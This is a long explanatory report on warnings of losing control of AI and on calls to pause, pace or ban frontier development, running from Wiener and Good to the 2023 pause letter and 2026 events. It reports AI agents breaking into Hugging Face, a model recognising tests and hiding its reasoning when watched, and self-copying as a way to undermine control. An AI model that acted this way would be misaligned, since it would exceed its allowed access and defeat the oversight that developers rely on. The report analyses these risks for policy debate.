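# Warnings of losing control of AI, and the call to slow down, from the people who build and use it

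## What losing control means and what the calls ask for

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train models that write text, program, do mathematics and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Since 2023, a growing number of people who build these models or work with them daily have publicly warned that humans may be unable to control stronger ones, and have asked for the work to slow, pause or stop. By the end of November 2026, company heads were making similar requests. *AI leaders beg* (2026), a column from the news site Axios reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called within a single week for new laws, shared limits or a global pact.

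The warnings concern frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and the few frontier companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Many also concern future superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans across most intellectual work. Bills and statements define superintelligence differently, which matters when they propose to prohibit it.

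### Sudden and gradual loss of control

People have lost control of AI when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system, or the use of many systems, though the literature has no settled definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system has to be and whether people could ever regain control. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, restricts "loss of control" to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

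In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's test agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. This was a loss of control under the senators' wording but not under the expert review's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats it as a grave warning, but concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. On the scale offered by Stix and colleagues, the break-in looks like a "deviation", which does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. The more severe levels are a "bounded" loss, which does great damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" loss, which is permanent and may end in human extinction.

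In the sudden form of loss of control, a system acts against its instructions and nobody can stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for this. The system must be able to undermine control, for instance by hiding what it does or copying itself to other computers. It must tend to use that ability. And people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, because agents still lost track of long tasks and could not complete key steps of copying themselves. That judgement predates the Hugging Face break-in and the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer, so it is less reliable now than the three conditions.

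In the gradual form, people hand over decisions until they cannot take them back, even if no machine ever disobeys. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes societies that depend on AI for so long that they lose skills, lose control of infrastructure or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. For example, a power company might let software run its grid for ten years and meanwhile retire the engineers who could run it by hand. The company could still switch the software off, but it would have no one left who could run the grid without it.

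*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) separates speed from disobedience, since a system could also undermine its overseers slowly. The recent warnings from inside the companies mostly concern disobedient systems. Training new models more slowly would do less about dependence, since people can come to depend on existing models.

### The argument for slowing down

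Most of the practitioners' case fits in the few sentences of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with the signatures of 1,171 employees of frontier companies. Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. AI capability is growing faster than people's ability to understand and control it.
2. A few companies set that speed.
3. Competition keeps each of them from slowing down alone.
4. So something has to slow them together.

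Judging whether AI capability is growing faster than people's ability to control it requires measuring both, but only capability has a decent measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. In a November 2026 post for OpenAI, he described new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerging as the score fell, and he expects the usual ways of auditing a model's behaviour to degrade as it falls further. Control has only indirect measures. For example, Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning once told that someone was reading it. Findings like these support the claim that capability is growing faster than control. Evidence against it would be capability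 levelling off, or monitoring that kept catching misbehaviour as models got stronger, which some experts expect. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for either side while models can recognise the tests.

The worry is greater because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build stronger AI systems, which then do the same. In its full form, no humans take part.

The claim that a few companies set the speed is easier to check. It holds if the strongest models keep coming from the same firms and everyone else trails them. An outsider reaching the frontier with few resources would be evidence against it, and Rodriguez mentions a partial example. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly after training it with a fraction of the computing power. If followers are only months behind, the leaders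 still set the pace, but a slowdown that binds only the leaders would not work for long.

Evidence of competitive pressure comes from both a former employee and a company's written policy. Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team in September 2026, wrote that colleagues in safety research feel "their companies are trapped in a race to build superintelligence", according to Choe's Associated Press report, *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM*. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. According to Rodriguez, a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but once a rival's AI can do all the work of AI research, the same pause might put the company several months of progress behind.

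Yet companies have slowed down alone. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, examines Anthropic's delay at length. These cases refute the strongest form of the premise, that no company will ever slow down alone. They don't refute the weaker claim that no company will hold back alone for as long as the safety work takes. Evidence against that would be a firm that keeps waiting while a rival overtakes it. Some people stretch the point about competition into a claim that advanced AI will arrive at much the same speed whatever any person, company or country decides. If that were true, trying to slow the companies together would be hopeless too.

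Besides these three premises, the conclusion requires that the extra time be useful and that a joint slowdown be possible without doing worse damage. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when a public letter asked for six months, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He now believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on alignment, the work of making a system behave as its developers intend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years are necessary. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that a slowdown probably has to include China. Knowing how fast alignment research is moving would do much to resolve this disagreement, but its pace is hard to see from outside.

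The best-known objection to joint rules is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the established firms they were meant to restrain. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, argues that Amodei's plan would have this effect because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models cannot. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that captured and centralised control of AI is the biggest danger. The effect on small firms would depend largely on how a rule is written. A rule that applies only to the largest training runs would cost them little, unless the threshold were later lowered.

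### What can be slowed

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing any of at least six activities. Pachocki gives the order in which a model is made. A company builds a very large computer and uses it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of data. Later stages of training draw out particular abilities, through methods such as reinforcement learning, where the model earns rewards for passing tests. The trained model is then deployed, or put to use, either inside the company (internal deployment) or with customers (release). Research on the next model is one internal use, listed separately because it affects all the other activities.

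| Activity | Example of a brake | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | A halt to new sites | Training on the chips already installed |
| Pretraining | A delayed start, or a ceiling on computing power per model | Further training of existing models |
| Later training | A stop to reinforcement learning until safeguards improve | Pretraining, and use of finished models |
| Use in AI research | A waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Research by people and older models |
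| Internal deployment | Safety tests before the company's own staff may use a model | Training |
| Release | Withholding a model from customers | All work inside the company |

Withholding a release is the form of slowing down that outsiders notice most, but it is among the weakest protections against loss of control. The company still has the model and can use it to speed up research, and thieves could still steal it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes staff debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. It also reports an Anthropic spokesperson's warning that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

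A waiting period directly targets recursive self-improvement by requiring a delay before a new frontier model may help build the next one. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier company. Anthropic's version exempts alignment and security work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as capability research.

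Brakes also differ in what triggers them. Under a checkpoint, building continues until a model shows a dangerous capability, and the company must prove that it can control the model before going further. Rodriguez likes the logic, since a safe model would face hardly any delay, but points out that the dangerous model already exists by then and that the proof rests on tests the model may recognise. A ceiling on computing power acts earlier, but it becomes less effective as researchers find ways to get more from the same chips. Pachocki proposes a mixture in which developers would agree on a measured level of capability and not cross it until their means of monitoring AI had reached a stated milestone.

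### Pause, pacing and ban

A pause halts a defined activity, usually the training of stronger models, for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A ban legally prohibits building a class of system, with or without a condition for lifting it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to pace AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard for an international deal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asks what Amodei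 would say to a pause that covered every relevant country. The question is fair because such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, leaving only the benefits and his belief in safe development as reasons to object.

In practice the terms overlap. The Axios column, for example, calls a 60-day waiting period a pause, though it would pause only one activity within a plan for pacing. So it helps to ask which activity a call would restrict, for how long, and who decides when the restriction ends. *Pacing the Frontier* calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown but, despite its title, does not yet call on anyone to slow down. Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators for verification. These are outside safety assessors who work within an AI company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz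 reports that companies have so far given them less access than that, partly to protect intellectual property.

The calls to slow down would not take away today's models, unless a proposal specifically included that. Rodriguez notes that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as before. But a long halt to data-centre construction might make existing models slower or more expensive as demand grew, because data centres also run those models.

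### What an insider can know

In this report, a practitioner is someone who builds, tests, sells or works daily with AI and speaks publicly from that experience, rather than in a technical paper. The term covers both the chief executive of an AI company and a programmer who runs AI agents all day at an unrelated firm, who have seen very different things.

Staff at frontier companies can report on internal debates and on models that nobody outside has used. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for her Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described internal models that concealed how they reached their answers, and tests in which keeping control had become difficult or at times impossible. These are first-hand observations, but they come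 from unnamed people and readers cannot check them. Outsiders can sometimes check what insiders report. When Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, experts pointed out that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power.

One of Mills's sources also predicted that models smarter than people will succeed in tricking them. The source's work at a frontier company gives this forecast only modest support. Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months is also a forecast. Pachocki expects the next gains in pretraining to bring transformative new capabilities, but says he does not know what they will be.

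Insiders also see little of each other's work. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI plays a growing part in building AI. Pachocki sees a steep acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining in the same year, but he attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. The two companies may differ, or the two men may be measuring different things. Either way, readers have reason to be cautious when one employee makes a confident statement about "the industry".

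Many people in the industry own part of the firm they warn about, and it is unclear whether this makes them more or less inclined to warn. Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November 2026, fell below their offering price in early trading on the day of Mills's report. They rose about 7 per cent on the morning of Amodei's second essay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day. Current employees also have jobs to protect, which may explain the unnamed sources, and a reason to believe that staying does some good. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, so a reputation for caution helps the company hire.

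Legal liability provides one partial check. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to pretraining in October, among the risk factors in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably delayed something. But Anthropic alone set the original date and decides when security is good enough to begin.

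## Warnings from inside computing before 2023

People who worked on the earliest computers already worried about keeping control of them, but hardly any wanted the work to slow down. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning by Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose ideas underlie modern computing. If a machine could think, Turing said, it might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" He expected people to feel humbled even if they could keep such machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments.

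### Machines too fast to stop

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) explained why an off switch might not help. His main example was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move on factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and from time to time it reviewed past games and adjusted the weight of each factor to match the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and that designers then lose track of how a machine reaches its decisions.

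Wiener thought people might eventually work out what a machine was doing, but by then it would have finished. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes are perfect. In Wiener's slower example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he learned too late that he should have stopped production six months before.

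Wiener wrote that if people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is close to what researchers now call alignment. He imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. He didn't expect obedience to solve the problem, because people want machines to be both intelligent and subservient, and he thought a machine could not be completely both.

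Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. But Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a will, because his bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do.

Wiener called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better, and he asked scientists to think harder about where those powers might lead. This was the closest he came to asking anyone to halt.

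### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Today's worry about recursive self-improvement grew out of this idea.

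Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that later writers often leave out this condition. He takes the condition to mean that Good did not expect people to work out the controls for themselves. If so, people would have to trust the machine's advice about control before they had any control over it.

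Good's argument gives better reason to expect improvement than an explosion. Each machine might improve only slightly on the one before, or need years of experiments and new hardware to do it. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it "odds on" that it did not. He gave little evidence either way, and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. It did not, which is a reason to distrust early forecasts but doesn't show that the reasoning about self-improvement was wrong.

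In the 1962 essay, Good also made an early proposal for international control. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, run by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He wasn't much troubled by rival American and Soviet machines, which he supposed would meet at a summit and decide to merge.

Good later changed his mind. In 1998, when a computing society gave him an award, he submitted a short autobiography in the third person that nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's assistant. In it, Good suspected that the word "survival" in his famous opening should be "extinction". He also wrote that international competition made it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, so he did not ask for a slowdown.

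The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had reached much the same view earlier. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected machines of greater than human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and listed human extinction among the possible results. He also argued that advances in automation bring such economic or military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first", even if every government in the world were terrified. But terrified governments would each have a strong reason to join a ban and police the others. Vinge assumed, without showing, that they could not enforce one. The researcher Katja Grace later argued against this kind of fatalism at length. Vinge did think people could still influence the conditions in which such machines first appeared.

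### Bill Joy asks for research to be given up

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, did ask people to stop. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped design three microprocessors. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) dates his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that people would merge with robots. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he took the idea seriously because he respected Kurzweil and because new work on molecular electronics had persuaded him that computers could keep improving for another 30 years. He estimated that by 2030 they might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

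Joy feared genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) as well as robotics, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." He also thought small groups or even individuals would be able to cause disasters, because the new technologies would need only knowledge, not large facilities. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

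Joy also worried about gradual loss of control. He quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, describing how people might let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but felt he had to answer the argument.

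Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge where the danger was too great. He cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents, accepted that checking compliance would be hard, and wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. He also wrote that he could imagine a day when he would be morally obliged to stop his own work. In today's terms, his proposal was closer to a ban than a pause. It also covered much more than AI, and much of his case rested on engineered diseases and tiny self-copying machines.

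In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer. But in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), he wrote that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies. He also called the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos short-sighted for doubting that faster chips would lead to smarter machines. Both men rejected relinquishment, but for different reasons.

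### The reply that society would slow things down

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that Joy had left people out of his account. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) compared his essay with 1950s predictions that every home would have its own small nuclear power plant. That never happened, because protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties drastically slowed nuclear power. Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetic engineering, which had looked unstoppable a year earlier. Since then, consumers had boycotted modified foods and the agricultural company Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

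On this view, Joy's warning might itself help prevent what he feared. Brown and Duguid gave the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted around 1800 that population growth would end in starvation. They argued that his alarm helped people avoid it. They complained that Joy, like Malthus, knew how to sound an alarm but had thought little about how to respond to one. This is a little unfair to Joy, who had proposed a response. Brown and Duguid simply expected pressure from many directions to work better than a decision by scientists to give up a field.

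Their technical argument was that robots could not learn "in any significant way" and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They concluded that worries about robots were premature. This conclusion was reasonable in 2000, but machine learning has since removed most of the basis for it.

The social argument has held up better, and it counts against Kurzweil and Vinge as much as against Joy. If the public and governments could slow nuclear power, no technology is guaranteed to arrive on schedule. How well the example applies to other technologies depends partly on how visible they are. A nuclear plant is large and has neighbours, while Joy feared work that a few people could do in a small laboratory. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, so in this respect it is more like the nuclear plant. But accidents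 such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl strengthened the opposition to nuclear power that Brown and Duguid describe. Relying on similar pressure against AI would be a poor plan if the first serious accident could be irreversible.

### The 2015 letter on research priorities

By January 2015, programs that learned from data could recognise speech and images well enough to be sold as products. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The institute had just brought AI researchers together at a conference in Puerto Rico. Leading researchers signed the letter, as did the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

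The signatories wanted more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, so that the systems "do what we want them to do". They did not ask anyone to slow down. An accompanying paper divided the technical work into four problems. Verification means checking that engineers built the system correctly, and validity means checking that they built the right system. Security means protecting the system from attackers. Control, which was Wiener's problem, covers what people can do if they discover they have built the wrong system when it is already running. The paper also raised the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence.

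A request for more research was easy to support, since the signatories gave up nothing by signing and some of them could receive funding. Musk gave $10 million for grants. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later became one of the best-known opponents of the warnings. Their signatures show that safety research had become respectable in the field, but are weak evidence of how dangerous each of them thought AI was.

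### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it aimed to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety.

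OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise addresses the fear, shared by Good and Vinge, that dropping out of a race is too risky for anyone. But OpenAI could easily avoid keeping it. Even if a rival had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI would have to accept that estimate and judge that the rival shared its values and took safety seriously before the promise applied. No outside body makes either judgement, and a company that has competed with the rival for years has strong reasons to doubt both. If OpenAI did keep its word, one competitor would leave the race, but the leading project would gain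 OpenAI's staff and might go faster. That project would then decide whether to use its lead to work on safety. Later company promises mostly depended instead on whether the company's own models had dangerous abilities.

### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In its first well-known act of restraint, OpenAI withheld that version, the training data and the training code, and released only a much smaller model. It was worried about misuse, such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam, and nobody suggested that GPT-2 might escape human control.

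Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in turn, studying the effects of each and sharing the models with outside researchers.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (announced as 117 million) |
| May | 355 million (announced as 345 million) |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while preventing other scientists from reproducing its results. Others suspected a publicity stunt, because journalists had tried the full model before most academics could. Critics also doubted that withholding the model would achieve much when others could build their own. In August, two days after the third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied computer science at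 Brown University, did so, publishing a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that they said took about $50,000 of cloud computing.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its partners had found some grounds for concern. In surveys by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector identified the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone.

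The lack of known misuse fits the critics' view that the danger was exaggerated. It would also fit a delay that worked, or misuse that nobody noticed, because people can't tell what wrote a convincing fake article. The copy by Gokaslan and Cohen is clearer evidence that one company's decision to withhold a model delays access by only months when a small team can afford to train the same thing.

OpenAI had also delayed only the release. It kept training larger models during the delay, and in May 2020 it described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the model it had held back.

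## 2023: a letter asks for a six-month pause

Few people outside the industry ever used GPT-3. ChatGPT, the free chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, had hundreds of millions of users by April 2023, according to *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023). On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that three years earlier most experts had thought such command of language and common knowledge was decades away. He believed many people in the field were anxious about the speed of progress but kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites.

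### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, 22 March 2023. It became public on 28 March, sooner than planned, because someone had shared an embargoed copy on social media. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

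During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not say who would check that companies kept to the pause. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

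Most work on AI could have continued during the pause, including selling GPT-4, building data centres and studying smaller models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring "more powerful" by the total computation in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold, but did not propose a number. It also conceded that the wider measures would take longer than six months.

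The letter mentions loss of control alongside propaganda and the automation of jobs. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The signatories quote this statement and reply, "That point is now."

### Who signed

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Two days later the institute reported that the signatories included over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. The total eventually reached 31,810. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads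 of several non-profits. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

The letter's early signatures included false ones for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then tightened its checks. PC Gamer also reported that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

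Of 37 signatories who explained in interviews why they signed, many had neither expected a pause nor argued for one, and extinction was not their main worry. But all of them thought that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI dangerously fast. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of concern about speed than of support for a pause.

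### Present harm and imagined minds

The first source in the letter's notes is a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which compares language models to parrots that produce plausible sentences without understanding them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to the letter in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They accused the signatories of ignoring three existing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

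They wrote that the race to build larger models is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They proposed that companies disclose their training data and model designs and be held responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists whose work companies had taken, to have a say.

The Future of Life Institute replied that people can work on present and future harms together, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. The letter did raise propaganda, unelected tech leaders and liability, so the charge that it addressed none of the existing harms goes too far. But the letter contained nothing about exploited workers or stolen data. Many of the interviewed signatories also worried about misinformation, lost jobs and corporate power, so their views were closer to these critics' views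 than the dispute suggests.

The critics' point about responsibility doesn't depend on whether the machines are capable. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the danger of uncontrolled systems had become real, but OpenAI had still trained the agents and set them to work.

### Should governments regulate research?

LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI and an early leader of Google's AI research, objected to the pause itself. In an April 2023 conversation, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called the pause a new wave of obscurantism. He compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he blamed for turning the region into an intellectual backwater. He argued that governments should regulate products that reach the public and leave research alone, because research also makes technology safer. Ng expected a model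 better than GPT-4 to help with education and health care, so he thought delaying it would also do harm.

LeCun's distinction between products and research does not clearly count against the letter. He said in the same conversation that OpenAI had stopped doing research and now developed products, so by his own standard governments could have a say over GPT-4's successor. Russell also complained, in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, that people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research.

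LeCun and the signatories disagreed mainly about when to act. LeCun wanted companies to try products on a small scale and withdraw them if they did real harm, so that AI would become safer over time, as cars did after starting out with poor brakes and no seat belts. That approach works when early accidents are survivable and the harm shows up in the trial. The signatories wanted safeguards in place before anyone trained the next model.

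The Future of Life Institute cited a precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for doing them safely. Ng rejected the comparison. No government can recall an escaped pathogen, he said, but governments can order a company to shut down its servers. Wiener had already explained that an off switch helps only if people notice the problem in time. Ng's argument also assumes that the system is still on the company's servers.

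LeCun and Ng both thought human-level AI was decades away. LeCun asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist, and Ng doubted that six months would matter when the goal was perhaps 50 years away. Amodei also thinks 2023 was too early for a pause, which gives their point about timing some support. But it is less persuasive to anyone who expects human-level AI much sooner.

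Ng also thought that competition made a voluntary pause unworkable, and that a law imposing one would be "terrible innovation policy". The institute answered that company leaders probably wanted a pause themselves, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to keep going. Ng was right that the companies would not agree to a pause. He opposed a law on the grounds that slowing the technology would do damage, and said little about whether governments could enforce it. Very few companies could train anything stronger than GPT-4 in 2023, which would have made enforcement easier.

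### Six months as far too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for about 20 years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. That March, he wrote in TIME magazine that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Scientists usually learn from failed attempts, but he expected nobody to survive a failed attempt at this.

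He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power in any training run, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought that preventing extinction by AI justified some risk of nuclear war.

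Six months was meant as a start, and the institute hoped the proposal would build political will for measures that would take longer. But if Yudkowsky was right about the 30 years, the pause would have ended with almost no progress on the technical problem.

His own proposal met a different objection. Accepting a risk of nuclear war makes sense to someone who is almost certain that AI will otherwise kill everyone, but someone who puts that chance at 10 or 20 per cent may find the proposal more dangerous than the problem. His defenders answered that countries would try diplomacy and sanctions long before an airstrike, as they do with nuclear proliferation, and that a treaty nobody would enforce is not worth much. The disagreement depends on how likely catastrophe is without a moratorium and how likely enforcing one is to start a war, and nobody had a reliable way to measure either.

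### The overhang objection

Another objection is that a pause might make later progress more abrupt. Companies would keep buying chips during the pause and could then train a far larger model in one step when it ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computing power in training. If laboratories can catch up this way, the pause delays progress less than it seems to, and researchers never get to study the intermediate models.

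If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five) in six months. The first model trained after the letter's six-month pause could therefore use at most about 2.2 times the computing power of the largest run before it. Without a pause, companies would have reached that size by the same date in smaller steps.

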